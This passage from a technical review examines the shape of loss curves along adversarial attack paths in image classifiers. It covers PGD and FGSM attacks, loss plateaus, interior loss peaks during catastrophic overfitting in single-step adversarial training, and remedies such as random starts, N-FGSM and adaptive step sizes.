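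φ′(1) = ε·‖∇ℓ(x + δ)‖₁

as long as no pixel value has reached 0 or 1. At a local maximum of a smooth loss, then, the end slope is zero only if the entire gradient is zero. For an ℓ2 ball the same holds with the gradient's Euclidean length.

In a linear model, the loss can still be rising steeply at the worst-case input instead of levelling off at a plateau. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) restates a theorem that, for a linear model with a convex loss, moving the score by the largest amount the budget allows always gives the worst case. In the straight-margin example, the loss rises at a rate of 7.86 at this worst point, faster than anywhere else on the path.

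Attacks on deep networks also tend to end at corners. Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and found most of the perturbation's entries at their limits, with similar results on ImageNet. An interior maximum is therefore unlikely to explain most plateaus, but the end slopes could still be small. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so even a tiny gradient can push a pixel value to its limit.

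Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure of how well an attack has converged:

c = ε·‖∇ℓ(x + δ)‖₁ − δ·∇ℓ(x + δ)

The second term is the end slope φ′(1), and the first is the largest value that slope could take for the gradient at that point. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, c fell towards zero as PGD proceeded, while the losses settled at widely different values. A value of c near zero can mean either a true plateau, where both terms are close to zero, or a steep climb into a corner, where both are large but nearly equal. Anyone using c to study the curve's shape would therefore have to report the two terms separately.

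The argument for interior maxima is also weaker for ReLU networks. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) analyses maxima inside the ball where the loss curves downwards in every direction. Between kinks, the cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network cannot curve downwards in any direction, so an interior maximum must be at a kink unless the loss is constant around it. The loss can rise steeply to a kink and fall on the other side, so it need not flatten out before an interior maximum.

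### Plateaus that come from the plot

A bounded quantity, such as the wrong class's probability, has to level off eventually, even if the loss keeps rising. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) shows this over the steps of an attack on an ImageNet network. Averaged over 1,000 adversarial images, the highest softmax probability jumped to nearly 100% within a few steps, while the highest logit kept growing. Cross-entropy is also bounded if the code keeps p_y above some small number to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. For example, a minimum of 10⁻⁷ limits the loss to 16.1.

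The loss in a targeted attack is also bounded. It is −log p_t, where p_t is the probability of the class the attacker wants, so it cannot fall below zero. Its gradient shrinks as p_t approaches 1, and *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports that this stops the margin in favour of the target class from growing over the attack's steps. An untargeted attack on cross-entropy does not lose its gradient this way, because the factor 1 − p_y in the gradient approaches 1 as the attack succeeds.

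Averaging over images can turn abrupt jumps in the loss into a smooth S-shaped curve. Suppose the loss of each of five images jumps from 0 to 4, at t = 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The mean loss is 0 at t = 0.25, 2.4 at t = 0.55 and 4 at t = 0.75. With many images, the mean at t is 4 times the share that have already jumped. The curve is S-shaped if the jumps cluster around the middle of the path and straight if they are spread evenly along it. Walter and colleagues found that the point where the loss starts to rise sharply differs between images.

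Psychologists encountered this problem in learning curves long ago. *Slow or sudden* explains that averaging over animals hides how quickly many of them go from novice to expert. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts the psychologist William Estes's warning that infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same average curve.

However, the mean of curves that never bend downwards never bends downwards either, so the mean loss can level off only if some individual curves do. If every image had a straight margin, the mean cross-entropy would start flat and keep rising, no matter how widely the take-off points varied. A median can bend downwards even when none of the individual curves does. Suppose one loss stays at 0, a second equals t, and a third stays at 0 until t = 0.5 and then climbs at a rate of 10. Their median stays at 0 until t = 0.5, climbs at a rate of 10 until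 about t = 0.56, and then climbs at a rate of 1.

The share of misclassified images is an average over images and is bounded between 0 and 1. If each image crosses the decision boundary once, the share at t is the proportion that have crossed by then. The curve of this share is S-shaped whenever the crossings cluster in the middle of the path, even if every image's loss is still rising at t = 1.

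### Measurements that separate the causes

The loss curves of a random sample of individual images show whether the plateau exists before averaging. If each curve is a sharp step, the mean curve rises gradually only because the steps occur at different points along the path. Aligning the curves where they cross the decision boundary before averaging them preserves the typical shape of a single rise.

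Plotting the margin beside each loss curve, at the same values of t, helps explain why the curve levels off. If the margin keeps falling at a steady rate, the flattening comes from the choice of plotted quantity. If the margin also falls more slowly, the network's logits are changing nonlinearly along the path, and plotting all of them shows whether the correct class's logit has stopped falling or the wrong class's logit has stopped rising.

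Two quantities describe how the loss behaves at the endpoint, the slope φ′(1) and the scaled gradient norm ε·‖∇ℓ(x + δ)‖₁. If both are large and nearly equal, the path ends at a corner of the ball with the loss still rising. If both are close to zero, the loss is flat there in every direction, and the share of pixel values at their limits shows whether the endpoint is inside the ball. If the slope is small but the gradient norm is large, the attack stopped too early, since some other direction within the budget still raises the loss. In a ReLU network, it is safer to estimate φ′(1) from the loss at two points just before t = 1, because the gradient computed at a kink may be the gradient on the far side.

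Extending the line to t = 1.2 takes a few more forward passes and shows whether the loss stays level, starts climbing again or falls beyond the adversarial input. The extra points exceed the perturbation budget, so they aren't evidence about robustness at ε.

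## Curves measured on ordinary and adversarially trained networks

The claim that adversarially trained networks have sigmoid-like loss profiles has no clear primary source. It comes without a named network, dataset, attack or sample of images, so nobody can check it directly. A sigmoid-like profile starts flat, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near the adversarial input. Published measurements along straight lines are consistent with the loss getting steeper after the clean input, but the evidence for levelling off comes mostly from attack steps, which need not follow a straight line.

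### Three networks on ImageNet

The most detailed curves come from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. They compared three Swin Transformers, image classifiers built from attention layers, with the same architecture but different training. The first had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training with three PGD steps at 4/255. The third saw only clean images, and its training minimised

0.8·ℓ(x) + 1.2·(ε/σ)·‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

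where ε is 4/255 and σ is 0.225. The network's preprocessing divides pixel values by σ, so a budget of ε becomes ε/σ in the network's own units. The product (ε/σ)·‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ is therefore the largest rise in loss that the linear approximation allows, and the weights make it count one and a half times as much as the clean loss.

Training with this gradient-norm penalty took 1.85 seconds per batch, compared with 2.94 for adversarial training and 0.75 for ordinary training. The accuracies under AutoAttack were:

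| Training | Clean images | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

Adversarial training outperforms the penalty by 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that the gaps at the two smaller budgets might have been wider if adversarial training had also used a smaller budget. In a separate test with 100-step PGD, the gap stayed below 10 points at every budget up to 32/255.

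The ordinary network's average loss soon passes 6.9, the loss of a classifier that gives all 1,000 classes equal probability. The average losses of the two robust networks are much lower, though they still rise considerably on the way to the adversarial input. Of these two, the adversarially trained network has the higher loss very close to the clean image but the lower loss further along the path.

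The gradient norm follows a similar pattern. The two robust networks have similar norms at the clean image, and both norms grow along the path, but the penalised network's grows faster. The slope of the profile cannot exceed ε·‖∇ℓ(x + tδ)‖₁, so a growing norm allows a steeper climb but doesn't guarantee one. These results fit the lower half of an S-shaped curve, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not describe any levelling off.

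Measurements at the clean image alone hardly distinguish the two defences, even when they include second derivatives. Over 3,200 images, the averages were:

| Training | ℓ2 length of gradient | Spectral norm of Hessian | Hessian norm divided by gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7 | about 10⁶ | about 10⁴ |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 | 2.15 |
| Adversarial training | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.17 |

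The curvature of the penalised network rises sharply relative to that of the adversarially trained one a short distance along the attack path. A quadratic approximation built from the clean image would not capture this rise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network may have overfitted to clean images. The penalty acts only at t = 0, so training can reduce it by lowering the slope there while leaving the rest of the path steeper.

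They also tried the penalty at other points. Applying it to images with random noise raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 51.66% to 52.04%. Applying it to PGD inputs gave 56.49%, slightly above adversarial training, but that run was a single epoch of fine-tuning on the adversarially trained network, which already had most of that robustness.

The penalty's effect also depends on the network's activation function. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, reached 6.82% accuracy under AutoAttack with its usual ReLU and 30.00% with GELU, a smooth alternative. The GELU result is close to the 32.64% that adversarial training reached on the same network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that the gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable, so gradient descent on a gradient penalty may not work. The ReLU network's accuracy on clean images also fell to 16.94%, so its training failed outright,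 and the result is not evidence that a low initial slope in a ReLU network tends to rise again later.

A test over the whole ball did separate the defences. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues drew two random perturbations η₁ and η₂ from the ℓ∞ ball and a random fraction α, and averaged the local linearity error

| α·ℓ(x + η₁) + (1 − α)·ℓ(x + η₂) − ℓ(x + α·η₁ + (1 − α)·η₂) |²

This measure compares the loss at a point between two perturbed images with a straight-line estimate from those two images. The mean squared error was 0.00355 for ordinary training, 0.0000186 for training with the penalty and 0.0000082 for adversarial training, which correspond to typical errors of 0.06, 0.004 and 0.003. An error of 0.06 is small compared with a loss that exceeds 6.9 under attack, so even the ordinary network's loss looks nearly linear in random directions. Random perturbations are a poor way to check linearity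 along the path an attacker would choose.

### How flat the start is

The loss curves for some individual images may start flat even though the average curves do not. The 1,000 validation images apparently include some that the networks misclassify even without a perturbation, which would be about 23% of them for the adversarially trained network. The paths for these images start on the wrong side of the decision boundary, where the cross-entropy loss is high and can rise immediately.

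The gradient norms that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report for another adversarially trained Swin Transformer show how much images misclassified before any attack can matter. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient at the clean image averaged 10.96 on images that withstood ten-step PGD and 75.90 on the rest. The rest made up 40.75% of all images, and more than half of them were already misclassified before the attack (23.14% of all images). A plot limited to correctly classified images would start at a lower loss and probably with a gentler slope.

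For a few images, the loss of an ordinary ResNet-50 appears to be nearly flat at the start of the path. Ten-step PGD at 4/255 failed on about 25 of 10,000 images (0.25%). The gradient norm averaged 0.030 for these images, compared with 3,021 for the others. AutoAttack left no image correctly classified, so adversarial inputs existed for these 25 as well. PGD probably failed because the network was so confident that the cross-entropy gradient had nearly vanished.

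For most images in an ordinary network, any flat stretch may be too short to see at this scale. Rahmati and colleagues measured the perturbations found by DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that crosses the decision boundary. They reported a length of 0.209 for an ordinary ResNet-50. Changing every value of an ImageNet image by 4/255 gives a length of about 6.1. If both figures use the same pixel scale, the boundary in the most vulnerable direction is only about 3% of that distance away. PGD moves in a different direction and would cross the boundary somewhat later, but still near the left edge of the plot.

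Adversarially trained networks are reputed to have sigmoid-like loss curves, but there is less reason than with ordinary networks to expect those curves to start flat, because adversarially trained networks have smaller logit gaps. In the simplified model that Seguin and colleagues analyse, a loss near zero corresponds to large logit gaps on correctly classified images.

### Flat curves that hampered an attack

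Ding and colleagues found flat curves of the logit margin in a CIFAR-10 network trained with an early version of their method, MMA training. Softmax cannot explain this flatness, because the margin is computed directly from the logits. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same maximum perturbation size for every image. MMA training instead looks for the misclassified point nearest to each correctly classified image and lowers the cross-entropy loss there, which pushes the decision boundary away from the image.

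The early MMA network had flatter margin curves along the paths of failed PGD attacks at 8/255 than a network trained with PGD at the same budget. Ding and colleagues concluded that this flatness made PGD less efficient at finding the nearest misclassified point, and that the resulting poor estimates could hurt training.

Flatness makes the location of the boundary harder to estimate, though it alone should not stop PGD, whose steps use only the signs of the gradient. Suppose an attack leaves the margin 0.2 higher than the best attack would. That difference moves the estimated crossing by 0.4/255 if the margin falls by 4 over a distance of 8/255, but by 3.2/255 if the margin falls by only 0.5. MMA training searches for this crossing along the PGD direction, so it would be sensitive to such errors.

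The remedy was to add the loss on clean images, weighting it one third and the MMA loss two thirds. Most curves then became steeper, even though the perturbed images had lower losses, because the clean images had lower losses too. For example, a margin that falls from 8 to 3 has a steeper profile than one that falls from 2 to 1, but it ends further from the boundary. A flatter profile therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a network is more robust.

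At a budget of 8/255, the MMA network trained with the clean-loss term had 47.18% accuracy, almost the same as the PGD-trained network's 46.47%. The PGD-trained network was more accurate at 4/255 (67.73% to 64.82%) and the MMA network was more accurate at 16/255 (18.91% to 12.33%), so the ranking depends on the budget. The plots include only failed attacks, so they don't show whether the loss levels off beyond the decision boundary.

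### How straight the logits are

DeepFool indirectly tests how close the logits are to linear over many images. It replaces the logits with their linear approximation, moves the input to where that approximation places the decision boundary, and repeats these steps until the label changes. If the logits were exactly linear, one step would reach the boundary.

Rahmati and colleagues ran DeepFool on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images:

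| ResNet-50 | Median steps | Most steps | ℓ2 length of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 15 | 0.209 |
| Adversarially trained | 2 | 4 | 3.618 |

DeepFool needed perturbations 17 times as long to reach the decision boundary on the adversarially trained network as on the ordinary one, but it took fewer steps. Its linear approximation therefore worked better on the adversarially trained network, even over a much greater distance.

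Rahmati and colleagues plotted the logits for a single image along both the straight path and the bent route that DeepFool took, which had five steps on the ordinary network and three on the adversarially trained one. In the adversarially trained network, the curves for the two routes lay much closer together, and the logit difference was also closer to linear within each DeepFool step. The step counts over 1,000 images are stronger evidence than this single plot, but they don't show the shape of any individual curve.

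*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, a 2019 paper, measures departures from linearity more directly. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) tracks

‖ f(x + z) − f(x) − J(x)·z ‖₂

as the perturbation z grows, where f is the output of a late layer and J(x) contains its first derivatives at the clean input. In both random and adversarial directions, adversarially trained networks were significantly more linear than ordinary ones. The formula measures the whole output vector, so some of the error may have no effect on the loss.

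Sotoudeh and Thakur used their exact algorithm, ExactLine, to count the linear pieces on a path. If the input to a ReLU unit changes linearly from q at the start to r at the end, the unit switches at the fraction

−q / (r − q)

provided that this lies between 0 and 1. A unit whose input goes from −1 to 2 switches on a third of the way along, and one whose input goes from 4 to −2 switches off two thirds of the way along. Together they divide the path into three pieces. Deeper layers can split these pieces further, but most units never switch along a given path.

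Lines towards FGSM inputs crossed more linear pieces than lines in random directions. This is evidence against the idea that a network is especially linear in the direction where FGSM assumes linearity. Lines crossed fewer pieces in networks trained with PGD, and also in networks trained with DiffAI, which uses calculated bounds for the whole ball instead of individual attacks. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest that this lower nonlinearity may contribute to robustness.

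A count of pieces does not measure how much the loss curve bends. A path with a thousand tiny changes in slope can be almost straight and bend less than a path with two pieces that meet at a sharp corner. Reporting the change in φ′ at each kink along with the count would distinguish these cases.

Comparisons between weak and strong attacks also suggest that adversarial training lowers curvature. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* reports that simple attacks work about as well as complex ones on adversarially trained networks, whereas using many steps helps greatly against ordinary networks. It attributes this difference to the lower curvature. However, on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 20-step PGD still lowered accuracy about ten points further than FGSM did.

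### Curvature returns during training

Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, found that the loss becomes more curved with respect to the input as adversarial training continues. They studied this in connection with robust overfitting, where accuracy under attack keeps improving on training images but starts to fall on test images.

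They explain this with the quadratic approximation of the rise in loss, φ′(0) + ½φ″(0). Adversarial training lowers both the clean loss and this rise, so it acts like ordinary training with an added penalty on the slope and curvature that the attack exploits.

The penalty weakens when the attack becomes less effective. Suppose the budget is 1, two pixels each have a gradient of 1, and the only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one, at −3. Changing the pixels by δ₁ and δ₂ then raises the loss by approximately δ₁ + δ₂ − 3·δ₁·δ₂. FGSM raises both pixels by 1, which lowers the loss by 1. Raising one pixel by 1 and lowering the other by 1 would increase the loss by 3. Li and Spratling call this a conflict between gradients, because no perturbation can take full advantage of the first and second derivatives at once.

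To measure the effect, they divided the rise in loss from a training attack by the rise from 50-step PGD and averaged this ratio over images. A ratio near 1 means the training attack is nearly as effective as the stronger one. They found that training attacks lost effectiveness as curvature grew, which left the input gradients freer to grow and made robust overfitting worse. The theory assumes a twice-differentiable network, so they ran experiments to check its predictions on ReLU networks.

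Two studies of adversarially trained networks can measure different loss curves because one trained its networks for longer. The curve at the end of training may also differ from the curve at the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy.

### Evidence for an upper plateau

The main support for a plateau comes from work published in 2024 and 2025 on attacks that continue past the decision boundary. Walter and colleagues found that these attacks often end in regions where the network is confidently wrong and the loss surface is flat. They call these regions the "uncanny valley" and link the flatness to the network's confidence.

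However, the loss can still be rising where its curvature is low. With two classes and a margin of −6, the factor p·(1 − p) is only 0.0025, but if the margin is still falling, the loss rises 99.8% as fast as the margin falls. The measurements also follow attack steps instead of a straight line.

Vivek and Babu's curves of loss against perturbation budget are more relevant because the FGSM curve is close to a straight-line profile. In networks trained with their single-step regularisers, average test loss rose steadily with the size of both FGSM and PGD perturbations, and the two attacks produced similar losses even at the larger budgets. A steady rise could still include gradual flattening, but Vivek and Babu report none.

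Failed attacks also make an upper plateau less likely on adversarially trained networks. At the usual budget, the attack fails on more than half of the test images for the best networks, so those paths end before the decision boundary. The loss flattens most easily well past the boundary, where a small slowing of the margin's fall is enough. A complete S would be easier to find among successful attacks or at larger budgets, and anyone reporting one should state whether the sample included failed attacks.

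The average curve doesn't describe individual images well. *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (2020) measured the largest change in loss that an attack of fixed ℓ∞ size caused for each test image. The average change shrank as networks became more robust, but the standard deviation remained about as large as the average. For example, if the loss rose by 2 for half the images and didn't change for the other half, the mean and standard deviation would both be 1, and the average curve would end at a rise that no image had.

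### Whether the shape tracks robustness

Durgule compared loss curves with robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes, using small networks with two convolutional layers. One network was adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and another at 0.2, both with 20 PGD steps and equal weight on clean and adversarial losses. Durgule recorded the loss over 20 PGD steps for 3,000 images that each network classified correctly before the attack.

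Two adversarially trained networks had similar average loss curves, with final losses of 0.388 and 0.440 and a 13.7% difference in area under the curve. But their robust accuracies differed by nearly 60 percentage points. The curves show the loss over attack steps from a random starting point, not along a straight line from the clean image, so they only indirectly test whether the shape of the loss along that line is related to robustness.

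Two networks can in principle have similar losses but very different accuracies, because accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin. With two classes, a margin of 0.1 at the adversarial input gives a loss of 0.64 and a correct label, while a margin of −0.1 gives a loss of 0.74 and a wrong label. If every adversarial input had the first margin in one network and the second margin in the other, their robust accuracies would be 100% and 0%.

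Durgule's averages are too low for this to be the whole explanation. A misclassified image has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, so an average loss of 0.440 means that at most 63% of the attacked images were misclassified, and an average of 0.388 means at most 56%. Since clean accuracy was between 84% and 92%, a gap of nearly 60 points under the same attacks would be possible only if one network almost never failed. The curves and the accuracies more likely come from different budgets, for example if each curve used its network's own training budget while the accuracies used a common one. Similar curves would then be unsurprising, because each network would have faced the attack it had trained against.

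Durgule's networks differed more clearly in the number of steps before the first misclassification than in their loss curves. The equivalent measure on a straight path is the value of t at which the margin first reaches zero. If each path crosses the decision boundary at most once, these values give the accuracy under every scaled-down version of the attack, which the average loss curve does not. For example, the share of images that have not crossed by t = 0.5 is the accuracy when every perturbation is half as large.

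## Loss curves that rise and then fall before the adversarial input

Some networks classify both the clean input and the FGSM input correctly but misclassify points between them. Unlike an S-shaped profile, which is highest at t = 1, their loss peaks partway along the path and then falls, so the loss at the FGSM input is lower than the maximum on the path. Researchers have found these peaks mainly in networks that went through catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step adversarial training.

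### Why training at the endpoint allows a peak

FGSM training minimises the average over the training images of

φ(1) = ℓ(x + ε·sign(∇ℓ(x)))

This objective does not include the losses at intermediate values of t. If the loss were linear in t, leaving them out would be harmless, because the endpoint would have the highest loss on the line. When the loss is not linear, a weight update can lower φ(1) while raising the loss at t = 0.4, and later updates may not reverse that increase because the objective does not directly penalize it.

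The loss along an FGSM path always rises at first unless the gradient is zero. If training drives the loss at the adversarial input, φ(1), below the clean loss, φ(0), the loss must peak somewhere between the two inputs.

Suppose a two-class network has the margin m(t) = 3 − 20t + 25t² along the FGSM path:

| t | Logit margin | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.049 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.693 |
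| 0.4 | −1 | 1.313 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.0003 |

The classifier is wrong between t = 0.2 and t = 0.6, which correspond to perturbations of 1.6/255 and 4.8/255 at a budget of 8/255. A linear prediction from the clean input gives a loss of 1.00 at t = 1, far above the true loss of 0.0003. On the earlier S-shaped curve, a linear prediction was far too low.

If the budget were 40% as large, the path would end at the peak. The loss would rise slowly at first, climb fastest around the decision boundary and level off at 1.313. A sigmoid-like curve at a small budget can therefore be the rising part of a curve that falls again at a larger budget.

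*Ensemble Adversarial Training* described the underlying problem in 2017. Single-step training can reach a low training loss in two ways. Either no perturbation within the budget causes a high loss, or the attack's linear approximation fits the loss so badly that the attack finds only weak perturbations. The second leaves the network vulnerable.

The evidence came from ImageNet networks trained on a one-step attack towards the class with the lowest score. For an ordinary Inception v3 network, the loss after this attack averaged 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on the same 1,000 images. For the adversarially trained version, it averaged 7%. The adversarially trained network's gradient was larger on average, with a norm of 0.17 compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network, but it pointed in an unhelpful direction for the attack.

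Taking a random step of half the budget before computing the gradient raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so the gradient at the clean image was a worse first step than a random one. Training had weakened the attack as well as making the network resistant to it, since perturbations made on the trained network were also less effective against other networks. They caused an error rate of 31.1% on an ordinary Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for perturbations made on the ordinary Inception v3.

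These results show sharp curvature near the clean image, but they do not identify a stretch of the FGSM line where inputs are misclassified. Finding one required measurements at points along the line.

### Measurements along the FGSM line

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) ran the most direct test in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*. They took the images that a network classified correctly at both ends of the FGSM line and checked 100 points along each line. Their measure, distortion, is the share of these images that the network misclassified at one or more of the points. At a budget of 8/255, the points are 0.08/255 apart, so the check could miss only a very narrow region of misclassification.

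An 18-layer network was trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using FGSM from a random starting point. Distortion appeared in epoch 22, when robust accuracy, measured against seven-step PGD, fell sharply. Distortion disappeared between epochs 45 and 72, and robust accuracy recovered. Distortion then returned and persisted, and robust accuracy fell again and stayed low. With two-step PGD and with TRADES, another multi-step method, distortion remained at zero throughout training.

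As robustness disappeared in the final collapse, the average size of the seven-step PGD perturbations fell, so PGD was finding failures well inside the ball. The squared gradient norm rose to about 35 times its earlier level. A plot of an FGSM-trained network in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* shows the same kind of interval.

 That 2022 paper shows no such interval in a network trained with its own method, which encourages local linearity.

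Collapsed networks can classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the collapsed network classified 84.5% of clean test images and 95.1% of FGSM images correctly. It was right both before and after the attack on 84.4% of test images, so the FGSM step turned a wrong answer into a right one for roughly 11% of test images.

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) measured where along the line the network fails. Their network, trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, collapsed around epoch 13. Before the collapse, test accuracy fell steadily as the perturbation grew. In epochs 14 and 15, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the FGSM step (1.6/255) and rose again beyond it. They also tracked accuracy at 20%, 60% and 100% of the step during training, and after the collapse it was always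 lowest at 20%.

The peak also appears in averages over many images. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) ranked CIFAR-10 training images by the average norm of their input gradients during a healthy training run. They then trained a new network with a step of 14/255 at a budget of 8/255, which caused a collapse. For the tenth of images with the largest gradients, the average loss was highest in the middle of the budget, while the surface for the tenth with the smallest gradients was less distorted. Since averaging blurs peaks at different distances, a peak in the mean suggests that many of the large-gradient images failed at similar distances.

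### Whether the peak causes the collapse

Kim and colleagues suggest that the distorted boundary may be the reason for catastrophic overfitting. The order of events in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's experiment complicates this. They resumed training just before the collapse and evaluated the network batch by batch:

| Batches | Accuracy against ten-step PGD | FGSM line |
|---|---|---|
| 0–140 | Robust | Large perturbations do the most damage |
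| 140–392 | Falls to zero | Accuracy rises at 20%, 60% and 100% of the step |
| 392–784 | Stays at zero | Accuracy at 20% starts to fall |

In this run, the model lost its robustness before the peak became visible. For about 250 batches, perturbations along the whole FGSM direction were becoming harmless while PGD found failures elsewhere in the ball. A test at three distances could have missed a narrow peak, and Kim and colleagues used a different training attack, so the two studies may not conflict. But the peak could be a late result of the collapse in robustness rather than its cause.

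Catastrophic overfitting can also happen without an interior peak. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained another network with a single step of DeepFool, which chooses a different perturbation length for each image. Its robustness also fell to zero, though over about 30 epochs instead of one or two. Larger fractions of the DeepFool perturbation always did more damage than smaller ones. The perturbations had become too short to be useful for training.

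Two explanations from 2026 consider more than the loss along the straight path. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the weights of an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network and their running average every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. With the averaged weights, robustness stayed at 44–46%.

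Pan then measured training loss and accuracy against PGD along the straight line in weight space from the averaged weights to the current ones. After the collapse, the loss varied by at most 7.5% along this line, but the accuracy fell by 69–77% of its initial value. Undoing the change would therefore have barely affected the training loss. This is consistent with the objective omitting losses between the clean and FGSM inputs, and it explains why a peak can persist once it exists. It does not explain why the failure takes the form of a peak on the FGSM line, since many other changes to the network would affect the training loss just as little. Pan's theory also assumes drift without a persistent direction, which Pan says is false for plain FGSM training.

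The other explanation compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, a hidden association between a trigger pattern in the input and a particular output. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the network comes to rely on this information.

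To test the idea, they added a training term that pushes each perturbation away from the average perturbation for its class. With this term, random-start FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 ended with 33.99% accuracy against ten-step PGD, instead of 0%. They also found unusually large weights in collapsed networks, and penalising them prevented collapse in all three runs.

A trigger would explain why the loss falls after the peak. The perturbation damages the image's ordinary features from the first small step, because FGSM follows the gradient that raises the loss. If the trigger overrides this damage only when the perturbation is near full size, the network fails at small t and recovers by t = 1. Zhao and colleagues did not measure the loss along the line, so this remains an inference. It also fits awkwardly with their finding that the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost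 completely in collapsed networks, because a useful trigger should differ between classes. They conclude that the class-specific part is only a small component of the perturbation.

### Random noise

Random-start FGSM (RS-FGSM) draws noise η from the ball, takes one step of size α along the sign of the gradient at x + η, and clips the result back to the ball. Successive epochs train on different points around the same image, including some in the ball's interior, which makes it harder for the network to lower the loss only at one fixed endpoint.

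A random start does not always prevent collapse. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that RS-FGSM with α = ε collapsed on CIFAR-10 at budgets above 8/255, compared with 5/255 for plain FGSM. With longer steps, RS-FGSM collapsed at smaller budgets. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, a handwritten-digit network trained with a random start scored over 90% against its training attack but 18.0% against 20-step PGD.

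Random starts may help because they make perturbations shorter on average, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested this by stretching random-start perturbations to the same ℓ2 length as FGSM perturbations. At ε = 8/255, training remained stable when the original gradient step was at most 0.75ε, so whether a network collapses depends on the perturbation's direction as well as its length. A shorter gradient step changes the direction by leaving more of the random noise in the final perturbation.

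*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) introduced N-FGSM, which adds noise of up to 2ε to each pixel value, takes a full FGSM step and does not clip the result to the budget. Clipping can cancel much of the gradient step when the noise is strong. Without clipping, a pixel value can move by up to 3ε, so N-FGSM perturbations are longer on average than those of RS-FGSM. Training with N-FGSM still avoided collapse at budgets where RS-FGSM failed. The trained model's loss surface had no visible distortion and resembled that of a model trained with GradAlign, a penalty that keeps input gradients aligned. N-FGSM needed about a third of the compute that GradAlign did.

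De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the noise implicitly smooths the loss surface. This is plausible, because a narrow peak is hard to maintain when the training points keep moving around it. However, a plot of the smoother surface does not show how the noise produces it.

### Smaller and adaptive steps

Shortening the FGSM step brings the training point closer to the clean image and leaves less room for a peak. It also leaves the outer part of the ball untrained. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli varied the step while always testing at 8/255:

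| FGSM training step | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 93.21% | 20.13% |
| 3/255 | 90.71% | 33.36% |
| 5/255 | 88.22% | 36.38% |
| 6/255 | 91.91% | 0.11% |
| 8/255 | 89.78% | 0% |

The best step is just below the one that causes collapse, which is an awkward place to put a training setting.

Adaptive methods choose the step size separately for each image. Kim and colleagues check c evenly spaced points on the line, from t = 1/c to t = 1, and train on the first one that the network misclassifies. If the network classifies every point correctly, they train on the endpoint. With c = 3, the network reached 32.3% accuracy under AutoAttack after 3.9 hours of training. Seven-step PGD training took 11.1 hours and reached 39.4%, while random-start FGSM training took 3.2 hours and fell to 0%.

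A control experiment suggests that choosing the perturbation size separately for each image matters. When Kim and colleagues gave every image the average perturbation size that their method had used in that epoch, the network still collapsed. However, the method's checks can miss a peak in the loss. If an image is misclassified only between t = 0.1 and t = 0.3, the network classifies it correctly at all three checks, t = 1/3, 2/3 and 1. De Jorge and colleagues found that the method did not prevent collapse in every setting they tried, which is also consistent with some failures lying off the line.

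Huang and colleagues avoid the extra checks by making each image's step roughly inversely proportional to a running average of its gradient norm. Images with large gradients get short steps because they were the first to develop distorted surfaces, while the others get longer steps, which strengthen the attack. In a test on a wide residual network, this prevented collapse even though the average step was 10.8/255, larger than the usual fixed step of 8/255.

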